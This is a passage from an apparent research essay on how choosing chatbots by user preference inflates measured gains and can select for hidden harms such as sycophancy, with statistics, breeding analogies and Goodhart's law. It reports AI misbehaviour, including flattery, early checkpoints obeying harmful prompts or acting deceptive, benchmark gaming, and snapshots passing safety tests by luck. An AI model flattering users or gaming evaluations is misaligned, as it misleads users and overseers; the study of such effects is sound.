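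Andrews and colleagues also applied the methods to a real experiment, in which a charity sent 50,083 past donors either a standard letter or one of 36 letters offering to match their gifts. The best letter raised $1.52 per person, with an ordinary 95% interval of $0.83 to $2.20. The simultaneous interval was $0.40 to $2.63, the conditional interval −$47.66 to $1.42, and the hybrid interval $0.19 to $1.47. An average donation can't be negative, so the conditional interval's lower end is uninformative. Its upper end is more useful because, like the hybrid's, it is below the $1.52 the charity measured.

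The point estimates in this example are less reliable. The hybrid's best estimate was $0.20, well below the $0.81 raised by the standard letter. Only about 20 people gave anything in each of the 36 groups, so the averages were far from normally distributed. In simulations based on the same data, the corrected estimates were somewhat too low. Click rates and thumbs-up rates in a large test are much closer to normally distributed, but the rates of harms that affect only a handful of users are not.

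### Fresh data

A simpler way to get conditional coverage is to choose the winner with one set of users and measure it with another. Luck in the first group doesn't affect the second group's measurements, so an ordinary confidence interval from the second group is valid for whichever candidate won.

This is called sample splitting, and it leaves less data for each step. If a company with 60,000 users per candidate uses half to choose and half to measure, the standard error of each score rises from 0.2 to 0.28 points. The interval for the winner becomes 41% wider. The company also chooses less reliably, and with two candidates, its maximum expected loss from picking the wrong one rises from about 0.05 to 0.07 points. Andrews and colleagues add that splitting wastes information, because the data used to choose the winner also contain information about it. A refinement called data carving recovers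 that information but requires special calculations for each selection rule.

Splitting relies on fresh data, which remain valid however informal the choice was. This matters a great deal for chatbots, because the conditional and hybrid methods need a precise description of how the data led to the choice, such as "the highest return rate wins." OpenAI's decision in April 2025 weighed test results and user metrics against the impressions of expert testers, and nobody could write down the cut-off that it implied. The votes that LMArena plans to require after heavy private testing would provide fresh data, and a company can collect its own by running a second A/B test of the winner alone.

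If only the average scores are available, an analyst can still create two independent scores from each one by adding artificial noise, a method called data thinning. Let Y be a candidate's score, normally distributed with standard error σ. The analyst draws a random number ζ from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/4, and computes

score for choosing = Y/2 + ζ, and score for measuring = Y/2 − ζ

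Each of the two parts has a mean of half the original true value, so the analyst doubles the estimate at the end. The parts are independent because the positive covariance from sharing Y exactly cancels the negative covariance from ζ. The method is as precise as splitting the users in half, but it relies on knowing σ and on the scores being normal.

No correction is best for every purpose. In their simulations, Berman and colleagues found that the raw score predicted the winner's performance best when the candidates differed greatly, but cross-fitting did better when they were similar. Cross-fitting splits the data into parts, picks a winner using each part in turn, measures that winner on the rest, and averages the results. They also warn that removing bias usually adds variance. A company may get an unbiased estimate of the winner's gain that is too noisy to show whether the new model beats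 the old one.

### Choosing with a little randomness

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, keep all the data for both tasks and randomise the choice itself. When a single winner is needed, their rule selects candidate k with probability proportional to

exp(score of k ÷ (τ × spread of the scores))

where the spread is essentially the standard deviation of the candidates' scores and τ sets how random the choice is. As τ approaches zero, the rule becomes the usual one of picking the top score. The company decides how much measured score it is willing to give up on average, as a fraction q of the spread. Setting τ to q ÷ ln K guarantees that it gives up no more than that.

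Suppose ten candidates' scores have a spread of 0.3 points and the company sets q to 0.1, so it gives up at most 0.03 points on average. If only two candidates are near the top and the runner-up is 0.02 points behind, the runner-up is chosen about 18% of the time. If it is 0.1 points behind, it is chosen about once in 2,000 times. The randomness therefore matters only in near-ties, where the company has little reason to prefer either candidate.

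Adding a little randomness to the selection helps because it removes the sharp cut-off that makes conditional intervals wide. With randomness, a candidate just below the top score could also have won, so a narrow win is weaker evidence that the winner was lucky and leaves more information about its true value. In one simulated example, Bakshi and colleagues found that conditional intervals without randomness were 5.96 times as long as those from their randomized method. Splitting the data gave intervals closer in length to theirs but led to noticeably worse choices.

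The main drawback is practical, because a company has to commit to the lottery before it chooses and will sometimes release a model that didn't come first. Some managers will find this hard to accept, although using a lottery to choose between two models that differ by 0.02 points is not much different from choosing based on noise in an A/B test.

### Learning from past experiments

Bayesian shrinkage uses the results of earlier experiments to judge how much of a measured gain is likely to be real. If past changes had true effects that averaged zero with variance T, and the new measurement has standard error σ, the best estimate of the true effect is

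measured effect × T ÷ (T + σ²)

If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 points and the standard error is 0.2 points, this multiplies the measured effect by 0.2, so a measured gain of 0.5 points becomes an estimated gain of 0.1 points.

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether a Bayesian estimate also needs to be corrected for selection. One view is that the estimate already takes account of the data, so it doesn't matter which other results might have led to a different choice. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), a short paper from Meta, explains when this view is right. If a company tests many different changes and launches those that do well, it needs no further correction as long as the assumed distribution of true effects is correct. It does need a correction if it tests one change repeatedly and looks only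 at the tests that the change passed.

Simple shrinkage can fail if the assumed distribution is wrong. If a few changes have much larger effects than the rest, it badly underestimates them. Meta's method therefore shrinks large measured effects less. In the example above, it would reduce the measured gain of 0.5 points to about 0.31 instead of 0.1. This is safer if large effects sometimes occur, but it corrects less of the winner's curse if they don't.

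Mudd and colleagues tried the method on 167 experiments that Meta had later repeated with new users. Compared with the raw results, it reduced the average error in predicting the repeat result by 21%, while simple shrinkage reduced it by 12%. The ordinary 90% intervals were already right 92% of the time in this collection, so the method improved the estimates but not the intervals. Andrews and colleagues applied simple shrinkage to estimates of economic mobility in American neighbourhoods and found that it reduced the winner's curse but didn't eliminate it.

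A company that has run thousands of similar A/B tests can readily use shrinkage for return rates, but would find it much harder to use for a new kind of harm because it has no past experiments on that harm.

### Which kind of coverage to demand

Neufeld and colleagues argue for conditional coverage because an interval with only unconditional coverage can fail exactly when the company has chosen the wrong model, as in their Bonferroni example. The company is then also overconfident about that model. Neufeld and colleagues add that unconditional coverage doesn't easily yield a significance test, which is a drawback if the company wants to test whether the chosen model beats the current version.

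Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, argue the opposite. Conditioning discards the evidence that led to the selection, and they see no reason to do so. They show that for any conditional method of testing hypotheses, some unconditional method with the same overall error limit makes at least as many discoveries. They admit that this is mathematically trivial, since the conditional method itself qualifies, but they also give cases in which an unconditional method does strictly better.

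*Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (2025) argues that this neglects how people interpret a result once they know why it was selected. It also reports applications in which conditional intervals were narrower than simultaneous ones, so giving up conditional coverage doesn't always improve precision.

I think much of this disagreement is about what the interval is for. In Bakshi and colleagues' example of a drug trial, someone who picked drug A because it won and wants to know how well it works needs conditional coverage, but someone who wants to know whether winning drugs, whichever they are, work better than they used to may not need it. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in their *Online Appendix for Inference on Winners*, use decision theory to reach a compatible result, that each kind of coverage is necessary for good decisions in a different type of problem.

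For a single release, conditional coverage is the better standard, because users get one particular model and a guarantee that averages over all the models the company might have released may not hold for that one. Unconditional coverage could be enough for an auditor checking whether a company's claims have held up over fifty releases. When candidates are nearly tied, getting conditional coverage from the original data requires much wider intervals, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can easily avoid this by testing the winner again on new users.

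### The winner's measured harm

When a company chooses a model by user preference and measures harm in a separate test, the winner's measured harm is correct on average. But if both measurements come from the same users, a candidate can look both better liked and safer than it is. A candidate that happens to get contented users will receive more thumbs-up ratings, and those users may also report fewer bad experiences.

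The size of this bias follows from a short derivation. For each candidate, write

measured preference = true preference + σ × e

measured harm = true harm + ω × u

where σ and ω are the standard errors, and e and u are normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation one. Let r be the correlation between e and u for the same candidate. Then u = r × e + v, where v is unrelated to e. The company chooses by preference alone, so v still averages zero for the winner. If the candidates are equally well liked, the winner's e averages m(K), the same factor that determines how inflated its preference score is. Therefore

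average error in the winner's measured harm = r × ω × m(K)

If the candidates differ in how well users like them, the winner needs less luck, and a smaller number replaces m(K).

Suppose ten equally good candidates each go to 400 raters, who score the answers and report whether they found them harmful. The true harm rate is 10% for every candidate, so ω is 1.5 percentage points. If r is −0.4, the winner's measured harm rate will be too low by an average of 0.4 × 1.5 × 1.54, or about 0.9 points, so the company will see about 9.1%. An upper limit on harm designed to be wrong 5% of the time will be wrong about 14% of the time.

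In a large A/B test the bias is much smaller. With 60,000 users per candidate, a true harm rate of 2% and r at −0.3, it is less than 0.03 percentage points. Measuring harm on a random tenth of those users would make the estimate noisier but leave the bias unchanged, because ω would rise by a factor of √10 and r would shrink toward zero by the same factor.

The bias can also make the winner look more harmful than it is. This happens when r is positive. For example, a group that happens to contain more heavy users may return more often and also have more conversations in which something goes wrong. The same arithmetic would apply to a clinical trial that picked the best of several doses by its main outcome and then estimated side effects from the same patients.

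Andrews and colleagues' methods cover this situation, because they allow a company to choose a model by one outcome and draw conclusions about another. The analyst has to estimate the correlation between the errors, which is possible when both outcomes come from the same users. If the correlation is zero, the ordinary interval is valid without correction.

A safety screen creates its own bias, even when the errors are unrelated. A candidate whose true harm rate is exactly at the permitted limit passes half the time, and when it passes, its measured harm is on average 0.8 standard errors below the truth. In a test of 400 conversations with a limit of 10%, that is 1.2 percentage points. Slingshot AI's safety and sycophancy screen would have this effect on any prompt near the limit. Testing the winner's safety again on new conversations would remove the bias.

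In a longer version of the Meta paper with the same title, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) simulated selecting experiments that did well on two metrics, such as clicks and revenue, and then analysing only one of the metrics. Simple shrinkage overcorrected more when the true effects on the two metrics were more closely related. Meta's method was less biased, but its intervals became wider than necessary.

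### Outcomes that nobody measured

All of these methods correct estimates of something the company measured. Andrews and colleagues stress that they aim to evaluate the chosen option, taking the selection rule as given, not to improve the rule. A company could therefore apply every correction properly and still release a harmful model.

In April 2025, OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy. With a valid interval for the return rate of its chosen version, the company could have estimated how often users would come back during a period like the test, but the interval would have been equally consistent with a model that flattered them and one that didn't. To infer anything about an unmeasured trait, the company would have needed to know how that trait varies with the ones it did measure.

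## How selecting on one trait shifts another

The argument that choosing by user preference tends to select a more harmful model has three premises:

- The candidates really differ in some harmful trait.
- Candidates with more of that trait tend to score higher on the preference metric.
- The company's earlier checks have not removed the difference.

If these premises are true, the top-scoring candidate will be more harmful, on average, than one picked at random from the same group. That conclusion follows by arithmetic, but the premises are factual claims about a particular company's candidates, and each faces a serious objection.

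### Objections to the premises

Small changes in training can produce large differences in behaviour. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often obeyed system prompts that asked for harmful behaviour, such as buying fentanyl on the dark web. According to a passage quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts, though it doubted that this was the only cause. Another quoted passage describes an early checkpoint that sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because it had trained on transcripts from Anthropic's own research. Product features can also affect behaviour. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse, although it has no evidence of a broad effect.

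But the Claude examples come from early in development, and a company's finalists may be much more alike, since they usually share a base model and most of their data and training recipe. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* suggests that separate training runs may differ only in a few settings and look almost identical to an outsider. If so, the choice among them would matter little.

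*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an evaluation of how models behave under pressure, found that most aligned behaviours are correlated across models, with a single general factor explaining much of the variation. Self-preservation scores were the exception, tending to fall as the others rose. The best model averaged 4.66 out of 5 and the worst 2.92. The evaluation did not measure what users like, but if users prefer better-made models, choosing by preference might reduce most harms rather than increase them.

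That pattern holds across models from many companies, but it may not hold among one company's finalists. Suppose that capability and flattery vary independently, that users like both equally, and that harm rises with flattery as fast as it falls with capability. If the standard deviation of capability is twice that of flattery, as it might be across the whole industry, the correlation between preference and harm is −0.6. If it is half that of flattery, as it might be among finalists of similar ability, the correlation is +0.6. So when a company first screens its candidates for capability, as OpenAI did in April 2025, the correlation can change from negative to positive, and choosing the model users prefer then tends to select a more harmful one.

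The premise about earlier checks was clearly true of sycophancy at OpenAI in April 2025, when no launch evaluation measured it, but it is weaker now. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a safety report published in June 2026, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in the previous version. The card also reports small regressions, including that harmful system prompts can mislead the model more easily. *Claude Fable 5*, the card for a stronger model, reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely addressed these by changing the system prompt, and postponed fixing them through training until later models. A company can therefore remove much of a harm it knows to look for, but this doesn't help with harms it hasn't thought to test for.

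### How large the shift is

The size of the effect is easy to derive if preference and harm are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and expected harm changes linearly with preference. The derivation uses the correlation ρ between a candidate's harm and its true preference score, the standard deviation σ_H of harm across candidates, and the reliability R of the preference metric. R is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects true differences between candidates.

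A measured score is the true score plus noise, so its correlation with the true score is √R. If the noise has nothing to do with harm, the correlation between the measured score and harm is ρ × √R. A candidate whose measured score is z standard deviations above average therefore has an expected harm of

average harm + ρ × √R × σ_H × z

The top scorer of K candidates is on average m(K) standard deviations above the mean, where m(K) is the same expected maximum that determines the size of the winner's curse. This gives

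expected shift in harm = ρ × σ_H × √R × m(K)

With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.5, selecting on a perfect metric shifts harm by 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 standard deviations. If only half the variation in the scores is real, the shift is 0.54.

| Candidates (K) | Shift in harm, perfect metric | Shift in harm, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
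| 10 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 1.12 | 0.80 |

These figures assume a correlation of 0.5 and are in standard deviations of harm, so their practical importance depends on how much the candidates differ in harm. If ten candidates endorse bad plans in 20% of conversations on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, selecting with a perfect metric gives a winner with an expected rate of about 23%. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points, the winner's expected rate is 20.3%. The shift is an average over many selections. With ten candidates and a perfect metric, the winner is more harmful than the typical candidate about four times in five.

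A good safety screen can more than make up for the shift. Suppose a company starts with twenty candidates, measures their harm perfectly, rejects the more harmful half, and releases the one users like most from the remaining ten. The screen lowers average harm by 0.80 of the original standard deviation, and choosing by preference adds back about 0.26. The released model is 0.54 standard deviations less harmful than the original average. A screen for an unrelated harm would leave the full shift of 0.77.

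### What a larger A/B test does

A larger test reduces noise, which shrinks the winner's curse. It also raises reliability, which strengthens selection for everything correlated with true preference, including the harm. The next table uses ten candidates with an average next-day return rate of 40%. Their true return rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and their correlation with harm is again 0.5.

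| Users per candidate | Reliability | Winner's curse, points | True gain in return, points | Shift in harm, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 240,000 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 960,000 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 6,000,000 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

With 60,000 users per candidate, most of the winner's lead is due to luck, which is unrelated to harm. Increasing the number to six million makes the lead almost entirely real and more than doubles the harm that comes with it. A company that knew about the winner's curse but not about the correlation would see its estimates become more accurate and wrongly conclude that its choices were becoming safer.

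A larger test increases both the true gain and the harm, but the harm per point of true gain stays the same. A deliberately small test would reduce the harm only by making the choice closer to random.

### When selection is harmless or protective

The shift has the same sign as the correlation, ρ. If users neither reward nor punish the harmful trait, and nothing else links it to what they like, then ρ and the expected shift are both zero for any number of candidates and any size of test.

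Selecting by user preference reduces harms that are negatively correlated with it. If users notice invented facts and dislike them, ρ for that harm might be −0.3, and choosing the best liked of ten candidates with a perfect metric would reduce it by 0.46 standard deviations. A larger test would then improve both safety and satisfaction. The same choice can reduce one harm and increase another, so it makes little sense to ask whether selecting by preference is harmful in general. The company has to know how each harm varies with the metric among its own finalists.

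### The same formula in breeding

Breeders call this effect a correlated response, a change in one trait that comes from selecting on another. The formula in Falconer and Mackay's genetics textbook multiplies the genetic correlation between the traits, the accuracy of selection, its intensity, and the standard deviation of the trait that changes. *Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits*, a study of beef cattle, uses this formula to predict how selecting on methane emissions would change the animals' feeding and growth. The study sets accuracy equal to the square root of heritability, the share of variation that comes from genes. Reliability plays the same role in choosing a chatbot, and m(K) is the intensity.

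Breeders also know that a better trial increases the correlated response, which is the change in one trait from selecting on another. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* calculates how selecting on instrument readings, such as acidity, changes what people taste, such as tartness. It holds the genetic correlation fixed, so the response depends only on the intensity of selection and the design of the trial. An A/B test with more users is like a more accurate apple trial.

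Choosing among models differs from breeding because an animal passes on only part of what got it selected, while a company releases an exact copy of the model it chose. The same true difference between candidates therefore has more effect in one round of model selection than in one round of breeding.

Breeding farm animals for one trait can seriously harm another. In *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production*, van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021) review evidence that decades of breeding dairy cattle for milk also made the cows less fertile, because the two traits have an unfavourable genetic correlation. They also describe how breeding programmes came to favour traits that are easy to record, such as growth, over health and welfare, which are harder or more expensive to measure. Chatbot companies have a similar reason to use return rates, which are easy to record.

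Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe an experiment on laying hens that a commercial breeder had selected for productivity in single-bird cages. The experiment compared them with two lines derived from a sample of the same stock taken twenty years earlier, one bred without selection and the other selected for the performance of whole groups. When housed alone, the commercial hens laid more eggs than either of the other lines. In cages of twelve, 89% of them had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54% of the unselected line and 20% of the group-selected line. Much of the difference was due to pecking and cannibalism, which cannot occur when a hen lives alone. The researchers left the birds' beaks untrimmed and the lights bright so that this behaviour could fully appear, whereas commercial farms prevent some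 of these deaths by trimming beaks and dimming lights. The result also reflects many generations of breeding rather than a single choice.

Selecting animals for production doesn't always change their other traits much. When breeders selected giant freshwater prawns for fast growth, survival changed by only 0.03% to 0.13% of its average, according to *Effects of selection for fast growth on survival rate during grow-out phase*. The estimated genetic correlation between weight and survival was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.09, so the true correlation may well be zero.

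A quail experiment that Muir and colleagues also describe suggests that breeders can change the correlation by changing the test. Researchers selected quail for weight at 43 days in cages of sixteen, caging relatives together in one line and assigning birds to cages at random in the other. A bird with aggressive genes caged with relatives has aggressive cage-mates that slow its growth, so selecting for weight also selects against aggression. Deaths from fighting and cannibalism were 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the random ones, and the family line also gained much more weight during selection. The correlation could change in the same way for a preference metric if it covered a period in which users felt the consequences of bad advice.

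### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when people use them for control. The familiar version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This covers several different problems, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four of them:

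- Regressional: choosing a high score also selects for whatever makes the score differ from the goal. If return rate reflects usefulness, flattery and luck, the top scorer will tend to have more of all three.
- Extremal: the relationship changes at extreme values. Among ordinary candidates, a higher return rate might mean a more useful model, while the very highest rates come from compulsive use.
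- Causal: someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A company could send daily reminders, which would bring users back without making the chatbot any more useful.
- Adversarial: someone with a different goal takes advantage of the measure. A developer who wants a high rank on Chatbot Arena can train on its data. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

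Choosing among finished candidates can by itself cause the regressional and extremal problems, but the causal problem arises only if the company changes something to move the measure. The correlated response in this section is regressional, but it differs from Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, in which the gap between measure and goal is pure noise. Noise makes the winner less good than it looks, but a higher score still means a better model on average. The situation is worse when the gap contains something that hurts users. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects, perhaps rightly, that the original law wasn't really about the regressional kind, but that doesn't change the problem described here.

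Whether users end up worse off depends on how much they gain from the other things the metric rewards. Suppose that a candidate's value to users is its usefulness minus the cost of its harm, and measure both in the same units. Applying the formula to each gives

expected change in value = (ρ_U × σ_U − ρ_H × σ_H) × √R × m(K)

where ρ_U and ρ_H are the correlations of usefulness and harm with true preference, and σ_U and σ_H are their standard deviations. If usefulness has a correlation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1, and harm has a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the bracket is 0.35. Harm rises, but users gain overall. If harm varies three times as much, the bracket is −0.15 and they lose.

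The number of candidates and the size of the test appear only outside the bracket, so they can't change its sign. In the normal model, choosing by preference therefore either always helps users or always harms them, however strong the selection. Selection that helps at first and then turns harmful, as people often describe Goodhart's law, would require a different relationship between preference and harm.

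### Heavy tails and thresholds

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pursuing a measure too hard is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the effect of pursuing a measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. The law is more likely to hold when this distribution is long-tailed, meaning that it produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does.

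Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result about selecting cases whose score exceeds a threshold, where the score is the sum of a true trait and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the trait, the expected trait among the selected cases falls back to its average across all cases as the threshold rises, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. If the error has a very light tail and the trait has no upper limit, the expected trait instead grows without limit.

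Assuming that traits are normally distributed can understate or overstate the danger of hidden harms. It understates the danger if, for example, one candidate in twenty has a fault that makes it extremely flattering, and users prefer models with this fault to any without it. Picking a candidate at random would release a faulty model 5% of the time, but choosing the best liked of ten raises this to 40%, and of fifty to 92%. The assumption overstates the danger if the rare feature is instead an excellent memory, which users love and which has nothing to do with flattery. Exactly one of ten candidates has this feature about 32% of the time. That candidate then wins however much it flatters, so its expected flattery is only average.

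Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores from reward models. When they used one model to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot, the scores were close to normal. Another test on random text gave ambiguous results. Both tests scored single responses, so they are weak evidence about how harm or return rates vary across a company's finalists. Kwa and colleagues add that their results for light tails assume the error is independent of the true trait, which doesn't seem to hold in practice.

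The average shift can also understate the risk when harm begins at a threshold. Suppose a model becomes dangerous to some users only if its tendency to flatter is more than 2 standard deviations above average, which is true of 2.3% of candidates. With a correlation of 0.5 and a perfect metric, the best liked of ten candidates crosses this threshold 8.9% of the time, or 6.4% if the metric's reliability is 0.5. With the perfect metric, an average shift of 0.77 standard deviations therefore nearly quadruples the chance of releasing a dangerous model.

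Users may also enjoy a little flattery but find a lot of it irritating. If so, the best-liked candidate will flatter moderately, and adding candidates that flatter more won't make the winner more extreme. The complaints about GPT-4o make this plausible, but they came after the model had done well with test users, so users may object too late to be protected.

### How strong selection is compared with training

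Choosing among a few candidates has a weak effect compared with training. KL divergence is a standard way to compare the two. It measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then averages these logarithms over outcomes drawn from the new distribution.

For selection, the calculation is short. Let F be the share of all possible candidates that a given candidate would beat. A candidate at that rank is K × F^(K−1) times as likely to be the winner of K as to be a random draw. The divergence is therefore ln K plus K − 1 times the winner's average value of ln F, and that average is −1/K. The result is

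KL divergence = ln K − (K − 1)/K

The formula gives a divergence of 1.40 nats for ten candidates and 2.93 for fifty. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is exact only if ties and repeats are negligible, and is otherwise an upper limit. For example, if candidates come in only two equally common kinds, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats however many the company tests. The paper studies choosing the best of several responses from one model, but the same mathematics applies to choosing among models.

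Choosing among K candidates can make a given kind of model at most K times as likely to be released, because a company can release that kind only if at least one candidate is of that kind. For example, a fault found in one candidate in a thousand can affect at most 1% of the winners of ten-candidate tests. If harm can't be negative, the winner's expected harm is also at most K times the average candidate's, however harm is distributed.

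Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Developers often have it maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

where β sets the penalty for moving away. As Kwa and colleagues explain, the divergence can grow without limit when the penalty is weak. They also work out what would happen if a chatbot behaved normally 99% of the time and gave one particular, extremely unlikely response the other 1%. It would be 13.35 nats from the original. To move that far by selection, a company would have to choose among about 1.7 million candidates. Training can make common a response that the original model would almost never have given, whereas selection can only find a candidate that already gives it.

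This comparison suggests that when a released model is far more harmful than its predecessor, training probably accounts for most of the change. But training also determines how much the candidates differ (σ_H in the formula). If a few training recipes produce extreme models, a 1.40-nat choice can have serious consequences.

### Testing a model without training it to pass

MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that using a test to reject models keeps the test informative, while training models to pass it usually doesn't. He illustrates this with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and gives the money to the first person who can. That person almost certainly speaks French, because nobody had a reason to prepare. Bob puts up a poster offering the money to anyone who can say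 the sentence in French, which gives people a reason to look up the translation, and the first person to see the poster does so.

A company that chooses among finished candidates by user preference is in Alice's position, so the relationship between preference and harm among its candidates also applies to the winner. This helps when the test favours good models, as MacDermott's does, but the relationship applies equally when the test favours flattering ones.

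The argument also relies on assumptions that often fail, even when the test is good. MacDermott accepts that the argument needs a reasonable supply of good models. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

It also treats each new model as an independent attempt, and a commenter on the post objects that the attempts would be closely related. The 50% chance in MacDermott's example assumes that each attempt has its own 10% chance of producing an aligned model. Suppose instead that the 10% is an average over two equally likely situations. In one, 20% of the developer's models are aligned, and in the other none are. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass in either situation. The passing model has a 69% chance of being aligned in the first and no chance in the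 second, so the overall chance is 35%. A developer who needed many attempts should be even more pessimistic, because repeated failures suggest that none of the ideas work.

When a developer runs the same tests on many versions of one model, a version can also pass by luck. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this problem about Claude Opus 4 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic had run the same evaluations on many snapshots during training, and nostalgebraist suspected that it would release the first one that passed enough of them. That snapshot could be a "lucky roll", no better than the other snapshots on anything the tests left out. Suppose every snapshot misbehaves at random in 5% of situations and passes if it behaves well in all of 40 test situations. Each has a 13% chance of passing, so a developer with ten snapshots has about a 75% chance of getting at least one that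 passes, but that snapshot still misbehaves in 5% of situations.

Two people who worked on Anthropic's report replied that this didn't describe the process well, because the team also used open-ended attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which changed as the model did, and took account of which evaluations had already influenced training. One of them conceded that the concern still applies, since a developer could keep adjusting a model until even its best testers found nothing wrong. The sycophancy and safety checks that companies run before an A/B test have the same weakness if engineers have spent months getting candidate models to pass them.

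MacDermott also admits that real developers use earlier models' scores to decide what to train next, rather than drawing new models at random. The more closely they follow those scores, the more their selection behaves like training. A company that builds each new set of candidates from the last winner follows the scores with every release.

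## Do users prefer harmful behaviour?

Choosing the candidate model that users like best makes a harm worse only if the more harmful candidates tend to score higher with users. Companies could check this using their own release tests, but none seems to have published the results. Researchers have mostly studied individual conversations and responses instead. They have found that people often prefer flattering or disempowering behaviour, at least when they rate it soon afterwards, though this preference varies and sometimes reverses.

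### Ratings of real conversations

The largest relevant set of real ratings comes from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", where the chatbot might leave a user with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that should rest on their own values. Examples include agreeing that a user is being persecuted, declaring a partner a narcissist, and writing a user's romantic messages word for word. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million ordinary conversations they analysed.

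Sharma and colleagues used a language model to classify a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, borrowed judgements or borrowed decisions each had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the sample as a whole. The pattern was similar across conversation topics.

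Some transcripts also contained signs that the harm had already happened. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-up ratings was again above average. When they had acted on the chatbot's judgement or sent a message it wrote, and the transcript showed signs of harm, the share was well below average. Many of these users said they regretted it. So users may give lower ratings once they recognise a harm, but a person who has come to believe something false usually doesn't know it. The contrast comes partly from how the transcripts were classified, because someone who thanks the chatbot for opening their eyes counts as having adopted a belief and is also likely to press thumbs-up.

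These ratings can't show that the disempowering behaviour caused the approval. People chose which conversations to have and which to rate, and a lonely user who is grateful for company might approve of almost any reply. We don't know how the same user would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. Some of the flagged behaviour may also be harmless, since a person may have good reasons to want help with a difficult message. Sharma and colleagues accept that their result could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

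The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training would reward such responses, using a standard preference model, which is a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 test conversations, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. For each of these, they sampled 32 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the preference model to pick the best. Choosing from more responses did not change the share of disempowering picks much.

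This result is informative because picking the best of 32 is strong selection. The top response scores on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten, so even a moderate overall correlation between the preference model's scores and disempowerment should have been visible. But the test conversations were artificial, and opposite effects on different conversations could have cancelled out. The test also used Anthropic's preference model, which had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, a protection that a company choosing models by raw thumbs-up rate doesn't have.

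### Randomised experiments on flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used random assignment to study how people respond to a chatbot that takes their side. Random assignment removes the problem that different people have different conversations.

They first tested 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The human rate of siding with them is 0% because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, though individual readers don't all agree with it. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of problematic actions, including deception and forgery.

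Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants, fixing their analyses in advance. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. The table shows how much it changed the average answer on a seven-point scale.

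| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

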